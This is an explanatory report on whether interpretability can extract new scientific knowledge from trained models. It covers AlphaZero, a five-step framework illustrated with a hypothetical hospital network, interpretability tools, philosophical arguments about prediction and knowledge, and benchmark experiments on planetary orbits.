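# Interpretability as knowledge extraction: does a trained model know more than its builders, and can explanation recover it?

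## The claim, its assumptions and the tools it relies on

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs. Most people who want such explanations want them to help decide whether to rely on a model. A smaller group of researchers treats a trained model as a store of information about its subject, such as chess, proteins or disease, and tries to obtain from it something true and useful that people did not have. This is called knowledge extraction. It is also called "microscope AI" because the model serves as an instrument for looking at data.

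AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, makes the idea plausible. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of chess and no human games. It started from random moves and played against itself, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, which had won the 2016 championship for chess programs and was already well beyond any human player. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

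The program has two parts. A neural network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of how the game will end, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A tree search then plays out many continuations, spending most of its effort on moves that the network rates highly, and ends with move probabilities of its own, π. After each game of self-play, with result z, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

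l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search arrived at, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The network can therefore supply in later games, without any search, what the search worked out slowly in an earlier one.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and Silver and colleagues attributed its success to the network's picking out the lines worth examining. This is why people look for chess knowledge in the network. AlphaZero did not win by examining more positions, but it may not have used less computation, because each position required a pass through a large network.

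An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, supplied the best-known example. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) mentions the move as a famous instance of knowledge that only a machine had. The move alone can't establish that, because a Go player who studies it learns that it worked in that position but still has to guess why it worked and whether the network or the search found it.

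### Checking a model and learning from it

In a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, the Google researcher Been Kim said most of her work aims to understand a tool well enough to use it safely, by confirming that it reflects useful human knowledge. Her example was a network that diagnoses cancer from images of cells. A doctor would want to confirm that it responds to fused glands, as a pathologist does. If it responded to a bluish tint in the images, the doctor would have found a fault.

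Kim later took up the other aim as well. Her 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Beyond interpretability*, called for a language that would let people learn from AI, and a year later she co-wrote the AlphaZero study with Schut. For someone who wants to learn from a model, the bluish tint might be an artefact of how a laboratory stained its slides, or it might be a sign of cancer that pathologists have missed. Someone checking a model can treat any departure from human knowledge as a warning, but someone trying to learn from it is looking for those departures and has to tell discoveries from faults without relying on existing knowledge.

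Neither aim is new. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models and found them diverse and sometimes at odds: trust, causality, transfer to new conditions, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Trust and fairness are reasons to check a model, while causality and informativeness are reasons to learn from it. Researchers who want to learn from a model hope its patterns will give scientists hypotheses to test, or give human decision-makers information beyond the prediction. Lipton was wary of this hope because a model trained to achieve low error can do so through correlations alone. Simple linear models also had the better record in the study of nature up to then, though Lipton saw no theoretical reason why they had to.

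The aim of learning from models has since become a funded programme. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the interpretability company Goodfire sets itself two goals, guiding models to share human values and learning from them where there is something to learn. There are few completed examples. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) worry that much interpretability research has had little practical effect. The AlphaZero study is one of the few they place in their top category, for work that makes a concrete proposal and gives evidence that it works.

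### Two assumptions and a picture

Knowledge extraction rests on two assumptions. One, the superiority assumption, is that a trained model holds true information about its subject that its builders lack. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument that if an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed in some science, this suggests it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. The review's examples are protein structure and a system that reads medical scans better than people can.

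Superhuman performance suggests that a model knows something people don't, but it doesn't prove it, because performance has several possible sources. Schut and colleagues list three for superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people do not have. They leave computing power aside and count both of the others as superhuman knowledge. This broad definition makes sense for chess, where a new combination of familiar ideas can win games, but a biologist might care more about whether a model has new knowledge or is reasoning in a new way over existing knowledge.

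The recovery assumption is that explaining the model puts that information into a form people can understand and use. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, state this with little reservation. They describe explanation methods as the tools for "translating machine-learned representations into human knowledge", which is how people learn from the models. The article also warns that explanations can be illusory, and that those that mimic human reasoning can give readers a false sense of understanding.

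Schut and colleagues, borrowing from Kim's keynote, describe two overlapping sets, M for what the machine represents and H for what humans represent. In chess, the overlap, M ∩ H, is not empty, since AlphaZero arrived on its own at all twelve of the most popular human openings. H − M is what only humans represent. Knowledge extraction targets M − H, what only the machine represents, and Schut and colleagues object that most interpretability research has tried to fit all of M into the overlap.

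The picture is useful, but it makes the target look tidier than it is. Schut and colleagues say they use "representational space" and "knowledge" roughly interchangeably, but a model also represents false beliefs, which are not knowledge. These errors also lie outside H, or at least outside what people know. Schut and colleagues cite 2022 work by Lan and colleagues, which found that AlphaZero may be open to adversarial perturbations, small deliberate changes to the input that cause bad output. M − H therefore contains errors and accidents of the training data along with whatever people would be glad to have, so anything found there still has to be checked.

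### The five steps

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict an illness from 200 measurements of a patient's blood sample. The network returns a risk between 0 and 1. On patients from the same hospital who were not in the training data, it predicts the illness more accurately than the specialists do. Five claims have to hold for anyone to learn something new about the illness from this network.

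1. The model does better because of what it learned, and not because of search, computing power or a shortcut (a pattern that predicts well in the training data but does not reflect the process of interest). This fails if the ward for sick patients used a different brand of blood tube and the network picked up traces of the coating.
2. What it learned is true of the world. This fails if doctors treat patients with a high level of some protein early, fewer of those patients fall seriously ill, and the network has learned that the protein goes with low risk. The pattern is really there in the records, but the protein protects nobody.
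3. People do not already have it. This fails if the network has worked out each patient's age from the blood. Every doctor knows that the risk rises with age.
4. The method reports it faithfully. This fails if the network depends on the ratio of two proteins and the explanation names iron, which happens to rise and fall with that ratio.
5. A person can grasp and use it. This fails if the explanation is correct and takes the form of an equation with 4,000 terms.

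The superiority assumption covers steps 1 to 3, and the recovery assumption covers steps 4 and 5. All five steps have to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about one in three.

Steps 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. The blood-tube shortcut resembles one that Lipton imagines, in which an image classifier's training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier can learn to call every orange thing a basketball and still score well on new pictures of the same kind. The protein example follows a medical case that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues, whose model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, presumably because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. The two patterns fail under different conditions. The tube pattern disappears when the network is tested on samples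 from another hospital. The treatment pattern could hold in every hospital in the country and fail only once doctors acted on it by giving the "low-risk" patients less care. Testing on a second hospital is therefore a decent check on step 1 but can miss a failure at step 2.

Step 4 concerns whether the explanation matches the model, not whether the model is right. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) distinguishes three properties an extracted rule might have: fidelity to the model, recovery of the mechanism that generated the data, and validity under intervention. If the model is wrong, a rule can have the first without the others. A 2026 article on terminology, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, defines interpretability so that it requires no knowledge of the subject, and reserves "explainability" for the link to what the field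 already knows. By that definition, a researcher could fully interpret the hospital's network without learning anything about blood.

Opinion differs most over step 5. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that models may develop stable representations that affect their output but do not map cleanly onto human categories. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) treats chess engines as a preview of science, where theories predict accurately but no person can follow them, extend them or see their limits. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, also start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, but they treat the gap as a communication problem and propose coining new words to bridge it. The gap will vary from subject to subject, but there is a way to measure it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revives the idea of an "ultra-strong" learner, which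 passes on what it has learned in a form that measurably improves a person's performance. On this view, the strongest test is whether scientists taught by the machine can then solve problems they could not solve before.

### The tools

Most methods in use give post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Their faithfulness, or how accurately they describe what the model computes, is what matters at step 4. The alternative is to start with a model simple enough to follow.

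Several of the methods work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. For each patient, the hospital's network turns the 200 measurements into, say, 500 activations and computes the risk from those. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire applied four of the five methods below to a real model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood. Goodfire conceded that the features behind the model's predictions might be artefacts of data collection.

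A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to test whether a given piece of information can be read from them. The simplest version computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and compares it with a threshold. To test for information about age, the hospital would train a probe to sort patients into over and under 60 from the 500 activations, then try it on patients who were not in the training data. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it, which is why Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses. Someone also has to supply the labels, which is an important limit for knowledge extraction. A probe can reveal an unsuspected link between an illness and something people already measure, but it can't find a concept that nobody has thought of.

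Sparse autoencoders can. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. A feature here is a direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for one thing. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions on the list and f₁, f₂ and so on say how strongly each is present, the rewritten activations are

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

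and training, in a common version, reduces ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …). The first part penalises inaccuracy, and the part after λ pushes most of the f's to zero. The list can be much longer than the number of activations, on the theory that networks pack in more concepts than they have dimensions. For the hospital it might have 20,000 entries, with thirty active for any one patient. Researchers then look at the patients for whom a feature is strongest and try to work out what they have in common.

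That last stage relies on human judgement, and people readily see themes in examples. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which annotators gave the same direction in a language model quite different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from. The rewriting also loses information. When researchers put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features inside GPT-4 in 2024, the model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The method is still widely used, but Goodfire, which depends on it, wrote in 2026 that lists of straight directions do not capture the curved structure in networks, which researchers do not yet know how to characterise well.

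Attribution scores how much each input or feature contributed to an output. One family of methods uses the gradient, which measures how much the predicted risk would change if one measurement changed slightly. For a patient with a risk of 0.9, iron might get the highest score. The scores hold only for that patient. Lipton points out that moving a single pixel of an image can produce a very different map of scores. Gradients can also miss the main cause of an output. If high iron pushes the risk up until it levels off at 0.9, a little more or less iron changes nothing, so the gradient is close to zero even though iron produced the whole result. In 2018, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, Adebayo and colleagues found that some gradient methods gave scores that depended on neither the model nor the process behind the data.

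Intervention means changing an activation to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In a standard example, researchers run a language model on "the capital of Italy is", copy some of the activations into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer switches from Paris to Rome. The hospital could take an 80-year-old patient, set the supposed age direction to a value typical of a 40-year-old, and see whether the predicted risk falls. If it does, the network uses that direction, which a probe could not have shown. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because networks sometimes have backup components that take over when another stops working. An artificial value can also put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally works. Even a perfect intervention leaves step 2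 open, because it shows cause and effect only inside the network and changes nothing in the patient's blood.

Unfaithful explanations often read well. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists distinguishing accounts of a model's real computations from "human-imposed narratives" among the field's main challenges, and Sharkey and colleagues cite several explanations that convinced their authors but later turned out to be wrong. A common remedy is to use one method to propose an explanation and a different one to try to refute it. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How machine learning models encode knowledge* (2025), builds this into a four-stage procedure: decide what the explanation is for, locate the concept, verify that it influences the model's behaviour, then translate it for people. None of these stages tests the concept against the world. That test is easy in chess, where one can play the move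 and see the result, but in medicine it may require a clinical trial.

In distillation, researchers train a simpler model, such as a short formula or a decision tree, to reproduce the outputs of the complex one. For the hospital, the result might be a rule that risk is high if protein A exceeds three times protein B. Distillation helps more with step 5 than any other tool, since a doctor can remember the rule, question it and try it on the next patient. It helps less with step 4, because two quite different computations can produce nearly the same boundary between answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rules extracted this way often approximate that boundary but leave open how the network computes it.

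Simple models also tend to be less accurate, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) acknowledges. Vinuesa and colleagues think the lost accuracy can be worth accepting. They point to Galileo, whose theory of constant gravity was better for ignoring air resistance, which physicists could add later. This reasoning works when the simple model captures what nobody knew. With the hospital's network, the simple rule may well capture what doctors already knew and leave out what was new. Suppose the one-line rule matches the network on 95 patients out of 100. If the remaining five are the patients on whom the network beat the specialists, distillation has lost the knowledge that the doctors lacked.

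## Philosophical arguments about whether accurate prediction amounts to knowledge

The superiority assumption bases a claim about knowledge on a fact about performance, such as the hospital network predicting an illness better than the specialists do. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The model predicts cases it has not seen more accurately than the experts do.
2. Nothing can predict many unseen cases accurately without having captured regularities in the subject.
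3. Experts who had the same regularities would predict as accurately as the model.
4. Therefore the model has captured regularities that the experts lack.

If the argument works, it secures steps 1 to 3 and leaves open whether anyone can get the regularities out.

### From success to knowledge

The first premise is the easiest to check, but the usual test is not enough. It uses patients held back from the same hospital's data, so a network that relies on the coating on blood tubes will still pass. The comparison with experts can also be unfair. If the specialists saw only the 200 numbers, they lost at a task they never do in practice, because they normally examine the patient and ask questions. The result would show that the network reads blood panels better than they do, but not that it understands the illness better.

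The third premise is the weakest, because people often know things that they fail to apply. Suppose the illness depends on five measurements. The specialists know all five and weigh them correctly on average, but their individual judgements vary with fatigue and mood. A program that applied their average rule every time would be more accurate than they are, and they would learn nothing about the illness from studying it. Chess endgame tables are a purer case. They list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, and a computer builds them by working backwards from the final positions. No grandmaster can match the tables, yet everything in them follows from rules that a child can learn. Mathematicians count newly derived consequences of familiar rules as new knowledge, and by that standard the tables hold plenty of it. But the machine's advantage came from computing,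 not from any regularity it found in data.

Philosophers have worked hardest on the second premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend it by adapting the "no miracles" argument about science, which Hilary Putnam made famous. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about things nobody had yet observed. If the theories were far from the truth, this success would be a miracle. So they are probably close to the truth, and the things they mention, such as electrons, are probably real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the same reasoning to trained networks. Networks also predict new cases with great accuracy, so their internal features probably correspond to things in the world, and their computations are probably a useful guide to how those things behave.

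Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, reach a more guarded conclusion from cases such as AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. They hold that if the original argument is sound, a version for AI is sound too. A philosopher who rejects the original argument can accept this conditional claim without concluding anything about networks. In the abstract of a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, one of the three doubts even the conditional claim, promising two objections to the 2024 version and a replacement based on a weaker notion called "quasi-representation".

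In its simplest form the argument also ignores base rates. A network that matches the world may be much likelier to predict well than one that doesn't, but if matching networks are rare, most good predictors will still be of the other sort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a repair by Dawid and Hartmann, which takes into account how often theories of the same kind succeed. Write S for predictive success and T for a network whose workings roughly match the world. Then

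P(T) = [P(S) − P(S | not T)] / [P(S | T) − P(S | not T)]

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / P(S)

Suppose that half of all networks trained on hospital records succeed, and that a network matching the world succeeds nine times in ten. If a mismatched network succeeds only one time in ten, then P(T), the share of all networks that match the world, is 0.5, and a successful network has a 90% chance of matching the world. If mismatched networks instead succeed four times in ten, because shortcuts also work on patients from the same hospital, P(T) drops to 0.2 and the chance for a successful network drops to 36%. The argument therefore depends on how often mismatched networks succeed. Requiring success at several unrelated hospitals lowers that rate a good deal, whereas a test on held-back patients from the same source does little to lower it.

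### Prediction without mechanism

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, doubt that accurate prediction leaves any explanation inside a model to find. They start by distinguishing a description of how something behaves from an explanation of why. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations are equally accurate, but only the first explains its result. A network that estimated heights from shadows would have captured a regularity and would satisfy the second premise, but anyone who took that regularity for an explanation would wrongly conclude that lengthening the shadow makes the pole taller.

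On Posner and colleagues' account, scientists look for mechanisms. They define a mechanism as a pair m = (V, f), where V is a set of entities with their properties and f is the activity through which those entities change. A good explanation covers many observations with a few mechanisms that scientists can reuse elsewhere. Ordinary training rewards a network for accurate predictions, however it organises what it learns, so a researcher who examines the network afterwards can find mechanisms only if training happened to put them there. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", and that designers have to encourage explanatory structure during training.

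Posner and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mixed. In networks trained on protein sequences, sparse autoencoders have recovered features for binding sites and structural motifs. Results were worse for Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. Their attention patterns, which show which inputs the network combines, reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. A second study found that such models predicted the effects of disturbing a gene no better than simpler methods did. Posner and colleagues call a planetary-orbit experiment the starkest case, because its networks predicted trajectories accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics.

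These cases fail at different steps. The protein features correspond to something real, but biologists already had the concepts, so step 3 fails. The gene networks picked up a real pattern in cells, and a biologist could learn from it which genes are active together. The error comes only from reading that pattern as a claim about control, which is a failure at step 2. The evidence therefore supports the claim that training for prediction does not reliably produce mechanisms, but not the stronger claim that researchers can never extract explanatory structure after ordinary training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several networks that did learn genuine algorithms, including one for modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face. Posner and colleagues favour an alternative called Mechanistic World Models, a blueprint for systems that would store reusable mechanisms from the start.

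Knowledge extracted from a model can also be useful without a causal explanation. A protein that gives early warning of an illness is worth knowing about even if nobody can say what it does in the body. The lack of a causal explanation is most serious when someone wants to act on the model's pattern, by designing a drug for instance, because they then need to know whether the protein causes the illness or results from it.

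### Evidence that links a model to its subject

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a common view that nobody can follow how networks work, which makes it hard to say why they returned one outcome and not another, and that this opacity limits what scientists can understand about the subject. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than opacity.

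Her main example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, which is far simpler than a neural network. Schelling wanted to know whether housing segregation could arise from people's individual preferences alone. He placed two types of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other type, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay in the minority, with as few as 30% of its neighbours matching it.

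Anyone can fully understand Schelling's model of segregation. But Sullivan says that when Schelling introduced it, the model did not explain why any real city was segregated, because nobody had evidence that the preferences it assumes drove real people's moves. It gave a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how segregation could come about. Surveys many years later provided limited evidence that preferences are one actual cause. If they had shown that institutional racism caused all of the segregation, the model would have been just as easy to understand but would not have explained segregation in any real city.

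Opacity can be harmless. Sullivan describes two programs for computing factorials (7! is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). One keeps a running product and the other repeatedly calls itself on smaller numbers, but they give the same answers. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials can use either one without knowing which it is. Similarly, nobody needs to track any particular coin on Schelling's board to understand why the pattern emerges.

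The Schelling example shows that transparency is not enough for understanding, but it is weaker evidence that opacity is a minor problem for someone who wants to learn from a network. Schelling put the mechanism into his model himself, so social scientists knew what to look for in real cities. With the hospital's network, nobody knows which link to test until someone finds out what the network relies on. Sullivan allows for this in her later restatement, where she writes that the inner details matter less than the higher-level features on which the model bases its decisions. The aim of knowledge extraction is to find those features. Her position then amounts to a division of labour, in which researchers use interpretability to propose a link and must establish it with other evidence.

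In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan also offers a way to resist the no-miracles argument. She compares machine-learning models in science to highly idealised toy models, which can succeed despite having little similarity to their targets. If this comparison is right, a network's success is no miracle even when its internal structure is nothing like the world's. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, notes that other philosophers commonly echo her view that link uncertainty seriously hinders understanding.

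### Many models, equally accurate

Even if an interpretability method describes the hospital's network perfectly, other networks that rely on different measurements may be just as accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of one event.

Two nearly identical variables are enough to produce it. Say that protein A drives the severity of the illness, and that protein B does nothing but closely follows A. Measure everything as a distance from the average, and let

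severity = A + e

B = A + d

where e is chance variation with a variance of 1, and d is a small independent wobble with a variance of 0.01. If A also has a variance of 1, the correlation between the two proteins is about 0.995. Now compare four models that predict severity from a weighted sum of A and B.

| Model | Weight on A | Weight on B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A only | 1 | 0 | 1.0000 |
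| Splits the difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0025 |
| Uses B only | 0 | 1 | 1.0100 |
| Sets one against the other | 2 | −1 | 1.0100 |

If w is the weight on B and 1 − w the weight on A, the prediction error is e − wd, so the average squared error is 1 + 0.01w². The model that ignores the real cause is only 1% worse than the one that uses it. On a test set of 100 patients, it would have the lower error nearly a third of the time, and the gap would reach twice its standard error only with about 1,600 patients. The random numbers that started the training may alone determine which model a hospital gets.

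A faithful explanation of the third model would identify protein B as the sole basis of its predictions. That would be correct about the model, so step 4 holds, but a drug that lowered B would not help patients. The fourth model is even more misleading, because its negative weight makes B look protective. With a larger test set, A would eventually prove the better predictor, but only because the laboratory measures both proteins equally well. If its test for A were much less precise than its test for B, B would be the better predictor, and more data of the same kind would never reveal the cause.

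In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici responded to this problem by proposing to look at all the models of a given type whose accuracy is close to the best, and to report the most and the least that any of them relies on a given variable. Among weighted sums like those in the table, a tolerance of 0.01 lets the weight on B range from −1 to 1 and the weight on A from 0 to 2, but the sum of the two weights stays close to 1. The data therefore support the conclusion that something A and B share predicts severity, but they don't show which protein is responsible. A biologist could find out by changing one protein at a time in the laboratory.

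The second premise still holds, since each of the four models has captured a regularity. But the regularity does not single out the variables that any one model uses to express it. Researchers who explain a single trained network seldom know how many other networks would have performed equally well. Control experiments have found a related problem within a single network, where several different circuits can account for the same behaviour.

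### What a Go program knows

This report has not yet said what it means for a network to know something. In *Challenge*, Daniel Filan (2021) challenged readers of an AI-alignment forum to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. He suggested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. Someone who succeeded could say how KataGo would respond to an opponent who copied its moves, without running it. They could also write a new program that played the same way, without copying the network's weights.

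Several replies said the task was too large for a person to grasp, and some gave reasons why it might not be possible to simplify. Part of what the program has learned could be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with whatever weights best predict winning, and there may be no shorter way to state those weights. One commenter would have accepted a machine that could answer any question about the program's play, and later suggested compressing what it has learned into a year's course for professionals. These are different standards for step 5, since the machine would give people access to what the program has learned one piece at a time, while the course would teach them some of it.

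Others doubted that the program knows anything in the relevant sense. One pointed out that being able to move an arm does not give people the knowledge to build one. Richard Ngo said that a trained network knows about Go in roughly the way a dog knows about running, and urged Filan to restate the challenge without the word "know". For Ngo, knowing something requires a mental model that fits reality fairly well and from which one can extract the thing fairly easily. The second requirement is a problem for knowledge extraction, because it implies that a network does not yet know anything that takes years of research to extract from it.

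The most troublesome reply concerned how a program's knowledge changes over time. Suppose a program's whole strategy is to train a system like AlphaZero for a million years and then play with the result. When it is switched on, it knows less about Go than a beginner, but by the time it makes a move it may outplay everyone. Filan answered that it knows different things at different times, so the task is to find out what it always knows and to have a quick way of finding out what it knows at a given moment. Real programs raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. AlphaZero's network rates a position at once, but its search may then reverse the rating for a reason that was nowhere in the network beforehand. Someone who studies only the network's stored numbers will miss whatever the program works out while playing.

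Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three stricter conditions, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern of activations in a network represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, so that a probe can detect it. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent. If researchers insert the activations for a property into a case that lacks it, the network should become more likely to treat the case as having the property.

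These conditions turn a vague question into one that researchers can answer with experiments. They allow for error by design, so a pattern can meet all three without being true, and step 2 can remain unsettled.

### Whether people could understand it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether people could understand what the network represents if it does represent something true and new. Like Schut and colleagues, they picture the machine's concepts and human concepts as overlapping sets. People may come to understand some of the machine's concepts outside the human set through effort or a good translation. Others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might matter to the machine's behaviour yet be impossible to put into human terms.

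Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are not a serious obstacle to understanding any intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The strong version is that people can understand everything important to how such an intelligence behaves, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. They may need time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. The idea is modeled on a result from the theory of computation, that a universal computer can simulate any other computer. If the principle is right, humans are universal in a similar way and can understand any intelligence in their own explanatory class.

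Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, depends on at least the weak version of the principle, they argue. They do not see how the research could proceed if most of what drives a network is beyond human understanding, and disproving the weak principle would give the field a reason to change direction. If the principle is true, then "Any Machine Knowledge can become Human Knowledge", and interpretability may be among the most important projects in modern science.

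They acknowledge that they offer no argument for the principle. They also leave open what an explanatory complexity class is, so nobody can yet say which networks the principle covers. The analogy with computers gives it little support, because simulating a system is different from understanding it. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in KataGo's network and arrive at its move without understanding Go any better.

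The claim that the field depends on the principle looks right when the goal is to certify that a network has no dangerous tendencies. That requires understanding most of what matters in the network, since the danger could be in the part that was missed. The claim looks too strong when the goal is to learn from the network, which requires only a much weaker optimism, that at least some of what is new and true is also comprehensible. If 95% of the hospital network's concepts were alien but the rest included one unknown risk factor that a doctor could grasp, extraction would have succeeded.

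### When an approximate explanation is good enough

Critics of post-hoc explanation, including Cynthia Rudin, who argues for transparent models instead, say that a completely accurate account of a complex network would be as hard to follow as the network itself. Any simpler account, they argue, must be partly false. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts both points but denies that they are fatal to post-hoc explanation, because science is full of simplifications that are useful though strictly false.

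Oh distinguishes the phenomenon, f, from the model's learned version of it, h, and from the explanation's approximation of the model, p. Critics usually compare p only with h, but in science the comparison with f is the one that ultimately matters. Oh thinks an imperfect p can help researchers understand f under two conditions. Under the first, "bounded factivity", researchers state where the explanation simplifies and claim truth only within those limits. Under the second, "mediated understanding", they treat the explanation as a source of hypotheses, which they test against the world and use to improve the next explanation. Researchers can learn even from a confounded model in this way, if the explanation exposes the confounding.

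The errors in the two approximations can add up. If the network is wrong on 10% of patients and a simple rule disagrees with the network on 10%, the rule could be wrong on anywhere between 0% and 20%. We can't determine the rule's error rate just from how often it matches the network, so the rule needs its own test on patients.

Oh also argues from human expertise. Experts often make good decisions but give reasons that do not match how they made them, and Oh cites studies in which experts' attention diverged from the reasoning they reported. People trust such experts because of their record, so it seems unfair to demand perfect explanations from a machine. This comparison is a good reason to rely on an accurate model without a full explanation, but it gives little support to knowledge extraction. If experts reconstruct their reasons afterward, a student who learns those reasons may not learn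 what makes the experts good.

The defence that explanations supply hypotheses is stronger. A scientist can get a hypothesis from anywhere, even a dream, and testing it does not depend on where it came from. On this view, a post-hoc explanation can be unfaithful in some details as long as it yields hypotheses that survive testing more often than the ones scientists would otherwise have tried. Only a record of successes and failures can show whether it does. Oh excludes methods that perform no better than random attribution, citing work that found many popular methods fall into this group. The defence therefore covers only methods that have already passed this basic test at step 4.

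*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), by Timo Freiesleben and co-authors, on which Oh draws, gives a more exact account of when interpreting a model supports conclusions about the world. In a traditional scientific model, each element represents something, such as mass or distance. The paper calls this elementwise representationality. The parts of a neural network need not represent anything in particular, but the network as a whole can still represent how the outcome depends on the inputs, which the paper calls holistic representationality. Researchers should therefore analyze the whole model, using what the paper calls property descriptors, and should not expect to find the answer in a single part.

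The procedure has four stages. Researchers first formalise the scientific question as a quantity that describes the phenomenon rather than the model. They then identify the quantity by showing that a perfect predictor would determine it. Next they estimate it from the model they have, and finally they quantify the uncertainty, including the part that comes from the model's errors.

The two proteins show what this achieves. How much weight a model gives to B is a question about the model, and the weights in the four models are 0, 0.5, 1 and −1. A question about patients is how severe the illness is, on average, when B is one unit above normal. Because A and B rise together, the four models' estimates all fall between 0.98 and 1.00, and the true figure is 0.99. The third question, what would happen to patients if a drug lowered B, fails at the second stage. Even a perfect predictor trained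 on those records could not answer it, because the records contain nobody whose B a doctor changed while leaving A alone.

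## Experiments where the right answer was known beforehand

A researcher who extracts an unfamiliar rule from a network has nothing to check it against. One solution is to train a network on a subject that people already understand and see whether the methods recover the known rules. If a method can't find the law of gravity in orbits that obey it, there is little reason to trust it when it finds an unknown law in blood samples. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa makes the reverse argument, that a model's success where people know the truth is some reason to trust it where they don't.

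These experiments can check three of the five steps: whether the model learned the law or a shortcut (step 1), whether what it learned is true (step 2), and whether the method reports it faithfully (step 4). Step 3 always fails, because people already have the answer. Step 5 is easier than in real use, because nobody has to get used to a new idea. A success is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who know the answer also know where to look and when to stop.

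### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the position of every body at regular intervals, rounded each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and made sequences of 1,000 observations. They trained the network, which had 109 million parameters, on 10 million of these sequences, only to predict the next position.

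The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is.

But accurate prediction does not require Newton's laws, since Kepler predicted orbits from the geometry of ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. To see which kind of knowledge the network had, Vafa and colleagues tested what it could easily learn next. When a learner gets only a few examples, its predictions for the other cases show which ones it treats as alike. A learner that had learned Newtonian mechanics would treat two planets as alike if their masses, relative positions and relative velocities were alike, because those quantities determine what happens next.

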